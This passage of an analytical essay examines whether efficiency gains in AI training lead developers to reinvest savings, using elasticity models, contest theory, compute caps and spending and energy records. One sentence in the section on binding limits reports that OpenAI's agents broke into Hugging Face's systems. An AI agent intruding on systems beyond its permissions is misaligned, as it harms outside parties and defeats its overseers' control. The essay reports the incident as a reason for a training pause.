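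Epoch AI estimates that these techniques could cut the pre-training needed for the same performance about tenfold. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can match the result with $20 million and $2 million. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, a multiplier of about 9. This multiplier is a rough figure based on limited data, and it varies with the test used to measure performance. It also excludes the experiments needed to make the techniques work.

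Savings don't always produce larger runs. OpenAI didn't apply the new post-training techniques at GPT-4.5's scale or beyond, and Epoch AI argues that it couldn't have done so in time. Post-training a larger model costs more because the model has to attempt every task, and each new technique needs testing at that size. High-quality tasks also take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI therefore seems to have pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI doesn't know how much that influenced the decision.

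A shortage of chips also discouraged larger pre-training runs. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, discusses what OpenAI would have needed to continue the old pattern with a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, thought OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs (the chips used for most AI work) at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them for the run. If 44% of OpenAI's compute was serving customers, as one estimate in the article suggests, the run would have taken over 70% of the rest. Scaling up from GPT-4's reported cluster gives a higher estimate of about 800,000 H100s for months, which is more chips than OpenAI had.

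OpenAI's R&D compute spending nevertheless rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The later $10.59 billion figure for R&D payments to Microsoft suggests the projection was, if anything, low. An assessor who looked only at the size of final training runs would have concluded that OpenAI had kept the savings as cash, even though its total R&D compute spending was projected to grow by about 80%.

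This is strong evidence against the rule that a saving goes into a larger final run, but much weaker evidence against Amodei's claim that savings go into smarter models, because experiments and post-training also make models smarter. It also doesn't show that the saving caused the extra R&D spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled during 2025, and the company would have expanded its research even without the saving.

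The boundary of the final run is also unclear. A developer may use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one. Counting only the smaller model's run leaves out compute that contributed to its performance.

### The models after GPT-5

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon use as much compute as pre-training, after which further growth would require more total compute. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless shortages of data or reinforcement learning tasks prevented it.

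OpenAI's subsequent releases mostly fit this prediction. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* describes as a return to training a new base model from scratch. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra's training run the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*.

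Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5 went up to 100,000 H100s, and Astra used newer, faster chips. Unless its run was much shorter, Astra probably used more compute than GPT-4.5. The number of chips alone can't confirm this, and no published figure gives Astra's FLOP or the length of its run. If the inference is right, OpenAI's more efficient post-training reduced the size of its flagship runs for about a year before larger runs resumed.

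### Which limit binds

Money was not the most pressing limit on reinvestment for Anthropic in mid-2026, although Amodei named it as the only one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes the prospectus as listing $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. That would pay for more than seven years of compute at the rate Anthropic spent in the preceding six months. OpenAI was more constrained at the end of 2025, with about $50 billion in assets, almost half of them cash, after an operating loss of $20.9 billion that year.

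Money could become the main limit for Anthropic too. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice the company's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* calculates that Anthropic would need hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup the commitments. A developer under that pressure might use a compute saving to get out of whatever compute contracts it can.

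Anthropic is short of chips. It told investors that customer demand consistently exceeds the compute available, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes paying customers running into usage limits and outages. A developer can't quickly fix this by spending more, because it often has to order capacity before it knows the demand. Lenders may also release money only as the hardware comes into service. Epoch AI describes a financing deal for Anthropic's chips in which lenders expect to do this in about 16 stages.

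Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers, including OpenAI, together probably used less than half. A laboratory could rent some of the rest by outbidding the current users, but additional chips would need more power. Tech Brew (2026) reports a cloud executive's remark that the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for".

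When chips or power are scarce, making training more efficient is one of the few quick ways to get more compute. A 1% saving on a run with 100,000 chips frees the equivalent of 1,000 chips for the length of the run, without a new building or power connection. But scarcity also makes those chips valuable for serving customers. A shortage therefore makes the developer likely to use the freed compute, but not necessarily for a larger training run.

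If a developer has run out of good text or well-designed tasks, more chip-hours on the final run may add little, so the freed compute is more useful for generating synthetic data, building and testing new tasks, or running experiments. When a competitor is about to release a better model, lack of time can also rule out a larger run, as it apparently did with GPT-5, and the developer may prefer to finish early.

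Safety became a practical limit on training in 2026. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. During such a pause, a developer can't use a more efficient training method to produce a stronger model, even if it has the money and hardware. It can use the idle chips to serve customers or do permitted research, but it can't realize the savings on the postponed run until training resumes.

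## Calculating how spending responds to cheaper training

When a developer can buy as much compute as it wants, its response to a saving depends on how much more training it wants at the lower price. The demand elasticity, ε, measures this. Together, ε and the multiplier m determine the new budget and the effective compute used to train the resulting model.

### From the multiplier to the budget

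Let c be the price of a unit of physical compute, such as a chip-hour. A unit of effective compute then costs p = c/A, because higher algorithmic efficiency makes each chip-hour go further. If demand has constant elasticity, the developer buys

E = k × p^(−ε)

units of effective compute, where k is a constant. The response to a saving follows in three steps.

1. The method raises efficiency from A to mA. With chip prices fixed, the price of effective compute falls from p to p/m.
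2. Purchases of effective compute rise by a factor of (1/m)^(−ε), which is m^ε.
3. Spending is price times quantity, so it changes by (1/m) × m^ε, which is m^(ε−1).

The number of chip-hours also changes by m^(ε−1). Putting the new spending into the rebound formula gives a rebound of (m^ε − 1)/(m − 1). For a method that doubles the efficiency of a $100 million run, the results are:

| ε | Spending | Effective compute, relative to plan | Rebound |
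|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 million | 1.00x | 0% |
| 0.5 | $71 million | 1.41x | 41% |
| 1 | $100 million | 2.00x | 100% |
| 1.5 | $141 million | 2.83x | 183% |

Spending stays fixed only if ε = 1, because only then is the exponent ε − 1 zero. Amodei's claim that spending stays the same therefore implies that ε equals 1, and his claim that spending rises implies that ε is above 1.

Economists often treat the elasticity as equal to the rebound, which is accurate for small efficiency improvements. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, explain that an elasticity of 0.5 implies a 50% rebound "on the margin". For larger improvements, the two numbers can differ substantially. With ε = 0.5, the rebound is 41% when efficiency doubles and 24% when it rises tenfold. With ε = 1.5, the corresponding figures are 183% and 340%.

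AlphaEvolve's 1% saving is small enough for the shortcut to work. On a $100 million run, spending would be $99.0 million if ε were 0 and $100.5 million if ε were 1.5. Training budgets change by far more than that for other reasons, so nobody could tell from Google's spending on Gemini which value was right.

Assuming constant elasticity is convenient but can give the wrong answer for a large saving. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026), a paper on cryptocurrency mining, uses a straight-line demand curve, along which elasticity falls as the price falls. Suppose a developer has such a demand curve, with an elasticity of 1.5 at the original price. When the price halves, the developer buys 1.75 times as much effective compute, and spending falls from $100 million to $87.5 million. The constant-elasticity formula gives a rise to $141 million. An elasticity measured from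 small price changes, such as the estimates of roughly 0.5 to 1.2 that Hull and Sattath cite for rented cloud servers, may therefore not show whether a doubling of efficiency would raise or lower spending.

A developer's response to cheaper chips is also an imperfect guide to its response to better training methods. Gillingham and colleagues point out that when people use a fuel for several purposes, its price elasticity differs from the rebound. Developers use chips both to train models and to serve customers. Cheaper chips lower the cost of both, while a better training method lowers only the cost of training.

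### The developer's profit problem

The value of ε depends on how much more a developer can earn from a stronger model. Let V(E) be the profit it expects from a model trained with effective compute E, before paying for the training. It chooses E to maximize V(E) − pE, so it keeps adding compute until the last unit adds as much value as it costs:

V′(E) = p.

Different shapes of V produce the elasticities in the table above.

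| How value grows with effective compute | V(E) | ε | Spending after efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stops at a threshold | W once E reaches the threshold | 0 | $50 million |
| It gradually approaches a ceiling | W − b/E | 0.5 | $71 million |
| Every doubling adds the same amount | v × ln E | 1 | $100 million |
| It rises as a power β, here 1/3 | b × E^(1/3) | 1.5 | $141 million |

In the logarithmic case, the condition V′(E) = p becomes v/E = p, so the developer's spending, pE, equals v whatever the price. Amodei's illustrative curve has this form if every percentage point is worth the same. On that curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, so a developer that chooses to spend $100 million must value each point at about $11.5 million. If it valued each point at twice that, it would spend $200 million both before and after the discovery.

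This weakens Amodei's explanation that companies reinvest savings because intelligence is so valuable. A high value per point explains why budgets are large, but whether they rise or fall after a saving depends on how quickly the value of additional compute declines.

If value V equals bE^β, with β between 0 and 1, profit is highest when bβE^(β−1) = p. E is then proportional to p^(−1/(1−β)), so ε = 1/(1 − β). This elasticity is always above 1, though sometimes only slightly. Doubling efficiency raises a $100 million budget to $108 million if β = 0.1 and to $200 million if β = 0.5. A developer that maximizes profit spends a share β of V on training, which gives a way to check an assumed β. If β = 1/3, for example, the developer should expect a $100 million run to bring in $300 million.

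When β is 1 or more, no run is large enough to maximize profit, so the developer grows its runs until it runs out of money, chips or time. The virtually unbounded demand described in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* would require something like this condition. Steady improvement from more compute is not enough, because the logarithmic case also has it and the budget there stays fixed as training gets cheaper.

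A threshold gives ε = 0 only if the developer would have trained the model anyway. Suppose a capability is worth $80 million and costs $100 million to reach. Nobody trains the model until a better method halves the cost, and then spending jumps from zero to $50 million. Coal use jumped in a similar way once steam engines improved on Savery's.

The realistic shape depends on what AI can do for its buyers. Epoch AI compares chatbots to cell phones. Once nearly everyone has a good one, a second is worth little, so cheaper training mainly cuts costs. If better models can replace human workers across many industries, the market grows with capability and β could stay well above zero. Epoch AI expects this second case, but that is a forecast about future models, and a developer making ordinary chatbots could have a low ε in the meantime.

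*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) derives a model's value from customer demand. It assumes that one developer without competitors sells text from its model, and that each customer pays only if the model's quality passes that customer's threshold. Combining many different thresholds gives a smooth curve, and a parameter γ determines how fast demand for more quality tails off. The highest price the developer can charge grows with the logarithm of quality when γ = 0, and in proportion to quality when γ = −1.

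For a large model whose serving costs are small relative to revenue, their profit function reduces to the power rule when γ is negative. Quality rises as the power α/2 of training compute, with α about 0.3. The highest price rises as the power −γ of quality, and revenue rises as the square of that price because the developer also sells more text. Multiplying the exponents gives β = −αγ. Even at γ = −1, the most favorable case that Hao and Merrill allow, β is only 0.3 and ε is about 1.4. Doubling efficiency would then raise a $100 million budget to about $135 million. At γ = 0, the budget would barely rise. (Their own theorem gives only upper limits on the growth of spending, and these are much looser.)

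Hao and Merrill also consider a developer that has run out of training data. Its best training budget is inversely proportional to hardware efficiency, so doubling that efficiency halves spending, as in the ε = 0 row. A training method that gets more out of each piece of data raises this budget, because it makes a larger model worth training.

So far we have assumed that m is the same at every scale, but it may grow with scale, as *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also notes. The developer would then have another reason to spend more, because a larger run would get a larger multiplier. For example, a transformer trained with compute C matches an LSTM trained with about C^1.39. If every doubling of LSTM-equivalent compute is worth the same, switching from LSTMs to transformers raises the value of a run to 1.39 × v × ln C, which is still logarithmic, and raises the best budget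 from $100 million to $139 million.

Of the arguments for Amodei's claim that efficiency gains lead companies to spend more on training, this is the best one that doesn't depend on assumptions about the market. Epoch AI makes a similar argument about several design changes in DeepSeek's V3 model, which it expects to work at unprecedented scales, making larger runs more attractive than developers had planned for. But many savings don't favor larger runs. Speeding up a kernel that takes the same share of every run, for instance, gives the same multiplier at every scale.

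### Rivalry between developers

A developer with competitors also cares how its model compares with theirs. Economists often represent this as a contest for a prize, known as a Tullock contest. In a simple version, each developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total effective compute. If N identical developers compete for a prize W, each one spends

W × (N − 1)/N².

With three developers and a prize of $450 million, each spends $100 million. The price of compute does not appear in the formula, so if all three adopt a method that doubles efficiency, each still spends $100 million, gets twice the effective compute and has the same one-in-three chance of winning. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives a more general version in which the cost of effort can rise faster than effort. When it does, contestants spend a smaller share of the prize, but that share still doesn't depend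 on the overall level of costs. This kind of rivalry therefore gives ε = 1 when all developers share the saving.

The result changes if only one developer has the method.

| Who has the method | Spending by the first developer | Spending by each rival | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $100 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| The first developer only | $108 million | $72 million | $252 million |
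| All three | $100 million | $100 million | $300 million |

If only the first developer has the method, it has a 60% chance of winning. Its rivals cut back because they are less likely to win, and total spending falls by 16%. An assessor who saw only the first developer's accounts would find a Jevons paradox, even though the industry as a whole was spending less. If the rivals later copied the method, their spending would recover to $100 million each, which the assessor could mistake for a response to a new saving.

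The prize in this contest is fixed, so a shared saving can't raise total spending. For that, the prize has to grow as models improve. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, connect the two by making the value of a model depend on its capability relative to competitors' models. When a rival improves, an existing model loses value even though it works as well as before. They call this *endogenous depreciation* and write the annual rate as

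δ₀ + δ₁ × g + δ₂ × gap.

Here δ₀ is ordinary wear, g is the growth rate of the best available technology, and the gap is the developer's distance behind the leader. Even the leader loses value at the rate δ₀ + δ₁g if it stops investing. This gives a developer a reason to reinvest a saving in training when its rivals have the same method. But a one-time saving moves the frontier only once, so it would cause a single loss of value for models that didn't use it, without permanently raising the amount developers must invest.

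Zhang and Zhang's numbers are too uncertain to show how strong this pressure is. Their formula and inputs give a δ₁ of about 2.8, so a leader that stopped investing should lose about 36% of its model's value each year. Their simulation gives 23%, which they report as a close match with the theory, but they calculated the theoretical rate with a δ₁ of 1.5. They also assume, rather than estimate, that economic value accelerates as models cross important capability thresholds, and much of the incentive to keep investing comes from that assumption.

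Their "structural Jevons paradox" concerns the price customers pay to use a model. When that price falls, businesses that build AI agents redesign them to reason for longer, remember more and use more tools, so each job consumes more text. Total spending rises if the price elasticities of the number of jobs and the text per job add up to more than 1. If the number of jobs had an elasticity of 0.5, for example, the redesigns would have to give text per job an elasticity above 0.5.

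In their simulation, Zhang and Zhang halve the price and report an elasticity of 1.42. They state that revenue increases, which fits a constant elasticity, where use rises about 2.7-fold and revenue rises by 34%. If 1.42 were instead a ratio of ordinary percentages, use would rise by 71% and revenue would fall by about 15%. The figure comes from a simulation they designed and doesn't measure how developers respond to cheaper training. Heavy use could make a better model more profitable, but that would affect ε only if it changed the shape of V.

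Competition can also weaken the incentive to reinvest. *Power Couple?* (2026) considers two AI developers that choose their models' capabilities and then their prices. Competition between them can reduce the percentage by which revenue rises when capability rises by 1%. This lowers β in the profit problem, and therefore ε.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which each lab's compute doubles every six months whatever it does. The labs choose only how to divide their compute between research and customers, so rivalry doesn't affect how much compute they buy. Gan finds that if one lab slows down, its rivals slow down by less, so the industry slows much less than it would under a rule that slowed every lab. A developer that kept its savings from cheaper training as cash might likewise have little effect on the industry's pace. The model can't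 be used to estimate how strong real rivalry is, because Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes racing labs use half their compute for research.

### Reinvestment when compute is capped

One small developer can buy more chips without much effect on their price, but the whole industry can't during a shortage, because manufacturers can't quickly make more.

Suppose the number of chips is fixed and developers use all of them for training. If every developer adopts a method with multiplier m, the industry's effective compute rises by exactly m, whatever the value of ε. The elasticity now determines the price of chips. At the old price, demand for chips would change by a factor of m^(ε−1). If the price changes by a factor r, demand changes by a further r^(−ε). Demand must still equal the fixed supply, so the product of the two factors is 1, and

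r = m^(1 − 1/ε).

Efficiency gains therefore raise chip prices only if ε is above 1. The table shows how a doubling of efficiency affects a developer that originally spent $100 million, assuming ε = 1.5.

| Who adopts the method | Supply of chips | Price of chips | Chips used | Spending | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small developer | Unlimited at the current price | No change | +41% | $141 million | 2.83x |
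| Every developer | Rises 1% for each 1% rise in price | +15% | +15% | $132 million | 2.30x |
| Every developer | Fixed | +26% | No change | $126 million | 2.00x |

Adding up what each developer would do on its own therefore overestimates the industry's response. In the last row, every developer tries to buy more chips but ends up paying 26% more for the same number. The higher spending benefits whoever sells or rents out the chips.

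With ε = 1, chip prices would not change. With ε = 0.5, they would fall by half under the formula, but in practice developers would move chips into serving customers before prices fell that far. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2026 and attributes it to surging use of AI models and newly funded companies buying compute. The rise is evidence that buyers bid up scarce chips, but it doesn't show that more efficient training caused them to do so.

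A cap can also make a developer look as if it has an elasticity of 1. Suppose a developer with an ε of 0.5 would like to spend $150 million but can get only $100 million worth of chips. After efficiency doubles, it would like to spend $106 million. That is still above the cap, so its spending stays at $100 million and its effective compute doubles. A limit on the money it can raise has the same effect. A constant budget under a binding cap is therefore weak evidence about ε, and a severe shortage can produce full reinvestment even when demand is inelastic.

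Export controls create such a cap for only some developers. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that "the embargo on high-end chips" is the company's main constraint. A developer in that position has a strong incentive to reinvest any compute it saves, but its existing chips limit how much it can gain. Competitors with more chips can use the same efficiency improvement, so the restricted developer makes progress without closing the gap.

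By the same price formula, if ε is 1.5, doubling efficiency raises the value of an additional chip to the restricted developer by 26%. The developer may have no legal way to buy one, so the saving strengthens the incentive to smuggle chips, a problem RAND identifies in the existing controls. If ε is below 1, the saving weakens that incentive.

Governments could also cap or tax compute. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* recommends either taxes or limits on total resource use, which no rebound can exceed. In the case with ε = 1.5 and an unlimited supply of chips, a 26% tax on chips would keep chip use constant when efficiency doubles, but effective compute would still double. To keep effective compute constant too, the tax would have to double the cost of each chip, and the industry would then use half as many chips as it did before the efficiency gain.

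A limit on the size of each training run is weaker than a limit on total compute, because developers can do more runs. It also loosens as methods improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022. If efficiency triples every year, the same model needs only about 1,000 by 2024. A government that wanted to hold effective compute constant would have to divide its limit by m after every improvement. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. It warns that developers may eventually be able to train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors.

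A cap might limit this growth by slowing the discovery of better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many known innovations researchers could have developed under various caps, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The analysis doesn't show how long those innovations would have taken if researchers had had less compute for failed experiments. Even so, it gives regulators little reason to expect that capping physical compute would stop effective compute from growing.

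## Checking the claim against spending records

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on a base model whose training had reportedly cost about $6 million. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about 17% of its stock market value. Epoch AI describes two opposite predictions. Some commentators thought developers would need fewer chips because each chip could do more. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox and thought efficiency would raise demand. Spending has risen a great deal since then, but that alone does not settle the argument, because developers might have spent even more, or much less, if training had not become cheaper.

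### What the $6 million covered

The figure comes from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the base model, V3. DeepSeek added up the hours its chips spent on each stage of training and multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
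| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total covers only V3's own training. It leaves out earlier research and the experiments behind V3's architecture, algorithms and data. It also leaves out the training of a separate model in the R1 series, from which V3 acquired some of its reasoning ability.

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours look plausible, though Sanderson and colleagues note that some people doubt the company's numbers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's published size and training data and predicts about 2.5 million hours, roughly 10% below the reported total. The check still relies partly on DeepSeek's word because, as Amodei points out, outsiders can verify the model's size but not how much text DeepSeek trained it on.

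Much of the alarm came from comparing the cost of one training run with the entire budgets of American companies. Amodei cites reports, which he can't confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, worth about $1 billion. That many chips could do all of V3's training in about 56 hours, or 0.6% of their annual capacity. He also says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model he compares with V3, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions.

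### Was the saving on trend?

Amodei argued that V3 would have been "on trend" even if it had cost one-eighth as much as the leading American models of a year earlier.

1. He guesses that the cost of training a model of fixed quality falls about 4x a year.
2. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay in January 2025. By that month, an equally good model should have cost 3 to 4 times less.
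3. V3 was weaker, by a factor of about 2 on the scaling curve, so a developer needed only half as much effective compute to match it. Multiplying 4 by 2 gives 8.

Reaching a factor of eight takes a full year of progress. But DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, and Amodei himself describes it as close to American models 7 to 10 months older. At 4x a year, that gap gives a factor of only 4.5 to 6.3. The factor also depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress.

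| Assumed yearly fall in cost | Expected fall over 7 to 10 months | With the 2x quality gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68x (Amodei's team, 2020) | 1.4x to 1.5x | 2.7x to 3.1x |
| 3x (Epoch AI) | 1.9x to 2.5x | 3.8x to 5.0x |
| 4x (Amodei's guess) | 2.2x to 3.2x | 4.5x to 6.3x |

The first two rates cover only better algorithms, so they understate the fall in total cost. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which fits Amodei's trend. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was 9 times cheaper, a larger drop than even that trend predicts. Amodei won't give the exact cost, and nobody outside Anthropic can check his estimate of the quality gap.

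V3 looks much more unusual when compared with a public model. Sanderson and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed no better than V3. That is 11 times as many hours as V3 took, although Llama was released only about five months earlier and a 4x yearly trend would predict a factor of about 1.8. Meta's model may have used an unusually large amount of compute for its date. Together, the two comparisons suggest that V3 was a large advance over the best openly available model but a modest one over the best private methods.

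If American laboratories already expected costs to fall this fast, as Amodei says they did, their plans already included the saving. DeepSeek's release would then have given them little reason to change those plans, and their spending in the following months would not show whether they reinvest unexpected savings.

### Spending after DeepSeek

Developers bought more compute, contrary to the simplest version of the pessimistic prediction, which was that they would buy less. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024. In 2025 it paid Microsoft $16.6 billion for research and for serving customers, according to the accounts Zitron saw, although some of that may not have been for compute. Anthropic's compute bill grew from roughly $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to about $9 billion in the first half of 2026.

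The 2026 figures are more informative than those for 2025, because developers had arranged much of their 2025 capacity before R1 was released. Total spending is also a better guide to reinvestment than the size of any one run, as GPT-5's smaller run showed.

Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues examined sustainability reporting by Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Meta and the data center company Equinix in *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026). All five companies describe more efficient facilities and continued growth, and none promises to limit its total resource use. Google attributes part of the growth in its data centers' electricity use to AI.

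These figures do not rule out a more careful version of the pessimistic prediction, which Epoch AI summarizes as the claim that companies will spend less than they otherwise would. Anthropic's bill could have quadrupled and still been smaller than it would have been with less efficient methods. Gujral and colleagues propose a "reinvestment test", under which anyone who claims that efficiency makes AI sustainable must show where the savings went. The same test should apply to the opposite claim, that savings pay for growth.

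### Epoch AI's thousandfold rise

Epoch AI makes the broadest empirical case that efficiency raises spending. Algorithms improved quickly throughout the deep learning era, yet spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold. Epoch AI argues that spending should have fallen if better algorithms always reduced it.

The record does refute the idea that efficiency always leads to lower total spending. But other things changed over the same period, and several of them would have raised budgets by themselves:

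- Chips became cheaper per operation, which made large runs more affordable.
- Scaling laws gave developers a reason to expect that larger runs would work.
- AI products began to earn money, and investors supplied far more capital.
- Developers began competing for customers with the best model.

Higher spending also raises efficiency, because developers find better methods partly through experiments and larger budgets pay for more experiments. Spending and efficiency would therefore rise together even if savings had no effect on budgets.

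Epoch AI estimates that pre-training methods improve by about 3x a year, which compounds to about 59,000x in a decade. With a constant elasticity ε, that gain alone changes spending by a factor of 59,000^(ε−1). Other causes have to explain the rest of a thousandfold rise in spending.

| ε | Effect of better algorithms on spending | Growth that other causes must supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Divides it by 59,000 | 59 million-fold |
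| 0.5 | Divides it by 243 | 243,000-fold |
| 1 | None | 1,000-fold |
| 1.5 | Multiplies it by 243 | About 4-fold |

The low elasticities look less likely because they require enormous growth from other causes. They are still possible, since there was hardly any market for large AI models a decade ago, and demand that starts near zero can grow by almost any factor. The elasticity may also change as the price falls 59,000-fold. The record is moderate evidence against an ε near zero, but very weak evidence about whether ε is above or below 1.

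### Energy records

Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026) asked a similar question about electricity in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*. They started with 897 models in Epoch AI's database and found enough information to estimate training time for 234, of which 132 process language or speech. For 131 of the 234, they multiplied the length of the run by the number of chips. For the other 103, they assumed the chips ran at 27% of their top speed and divided the training FLOP by that speed. They then estimated the energy each run used and the environmental impact of manufacturing its hardware.

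Energy use per training run grew exponentially between 2013 and 2025, even though chips did more and more operations per watt. Runs on more efficient chips tended to use more energy in total. Morand and colleagues call these results "consistent with rebound effect", but the results don't show that efficiency gains caused the growth. Newer chips are more efficient and newer models are larger, so chip efficiency and model size would be correlated even if efficiency had no influence on size.

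Their measure of software efficiency, FLOP per parameter, is weaker still. It stayed level or rose over time, and they conclude from this that growing demand outweighed the gains from better methods. But a developer can save compute by training a smaller model on more text, which raises FLOP per parameter. The measure doesn't hold performance fixed, so it can't show how much algorithmic efficiency improved or what happened to the savings.

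The individual estimates are also rough. For GPT-4, Morand and colleagues calculate about 33 gigawatt-hours, including cooling and other overhead, while Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026) cite an estimate of 7.2 gigawatt-hours in *The environmental impact of ICT*. Errors of that size couldn't create an exponential trend across a decade, but they would make it very hard to tell a rebound of 80% from one of 120%.

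*Expert Assessment* (2025) cites an older example from inside a company. Meta researchers reported in 2022 that the company's electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. This is better evidence than a correlation, since the researchers could see how the company used its computers. It is weaker evidence about training, however, because most of the power went to running finished models. Rottenberg and colleagues cite a breakdown from Meta's AI researchers that year in which running finished models took 70% of the power, training 20% and experiments 10%. The Meta evidence also predates ChatGPT, so it reflects recommendation systems and similar products more than today's large language models.

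*Efficiency is Not Enough* (Wright, Igel and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical case of reinvestment on a smaller scale. A researcher improves a model so that it trains on one chip instead of two, in half the time, which cuts each run to a quarter of the chip-hours. The researcher then trains for longer, uses more data and tests more settings, and ends up using more energy than before. For that to happen, the extra work must more than quadruple the amount of training. The paper offers this as a plausible illustration and doesn't measure how often it happens.

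### How the baseline changes the answer

It is easy to find a Jevons paradox in data centers as a whole by choosing the wrong baseline. Rottenberg and colleagues cite figures showing that from 2015 to 2022, data center workloads rose from 180 million to 800 million and energy use rose from 200 terawatt-hours to between 240 and 340. Energy per workload therefore fell by 62% to 73%, while total energy use rose.

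Attributing all of the growth in workloads to efficiency gives a rebound well above 100%. The result changes if workloads would have grown anyway. In the table, the expected saving is the energy that the efficiency gains would have saved on the baseline workloads.

| Workload growth without the efficiency gains | Energy use without the gains | Implied rebound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 TWh | 127% to 213% |
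| 78%, the same as the growth in internet users | 356 TWh | 55% to 93% |
| 100% | 400 TWh | 45% to 76% |

The second row is a more reasonable baseline than the first, although cheaper computing may have brought some of those users online. On that baseline, total energy use rose less than it would have without the efficiency gains. The same could be true of spending on AI training.

It is easy to make a similar mistake with Google's figures. Google reports that the energy used by a typical text prompt to its Gemini apps fell 33-fold in a year. Its total emissions were 54% higher in 2024 than in 2019. Rottenberg and colleagues mention both figures in their discussion of rebound, but both can be correct without being closely related, since the first covers one product over one year and the second covers the whole company over five.

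Studies of energy use outside computing can avoid some of these problems because researchers have more data and can compare similar households or drivers. Most of these studies find a rebound below 100%, as Epoch AI notes. This is a useful starting point for judging AI, but there is reason to expect a larger response in training, where efficiency gains reduce the total cost by more. If fuel makes up a quarter of the cost of driving, halving a car's fuel use lowers the cost of a mile by only 12.5%. Compute is the main expense of a final training run, so halving the compute lowers the cost by nearly half.

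### When computing's share of output fell

Computing has already had one long period of falling prices and growing spending. Epoch AI cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of US output in 1959 to about 1% by 2000. An observer in 1999 could reasonably have concluded that computing's share of the economy always grew as computing got cheaper.

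The share fell after the dot-com crash, while prices kept dropping. By early 2025 all computing hardware accounted for only about 0.6% of output. Epoch AI attributes this to many markets having filled up, as in its cell phone comparison.

Because the economy was growing, spending could rise even as its share fell, and Epoch AI says that the industry still grew modestly in absolute terms. The peak in 2000 also came at the end of an investment boom, which makes the later decline look steeper. Even so, the reversal is a serious problem for extrapolating from AI's record, because it shows that the response to cheaper computing can be strong for forty years and then weaken.

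Epoch AI expects AI to be different because it might replace human labor. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily buyers switch between two inputs. If it is above 1 for AI and labor, buyers will shift a larger share of their spending to AI as it gets cheaper. Labor receives about 60% of US output, a hundred times computing's share, so the market could grow for a long time before becoming saturated. That argument applies to AI that can do most jobs. For current systems, customers' responses to actual prices are more relevant evidence.

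### What customers' purchases reveal

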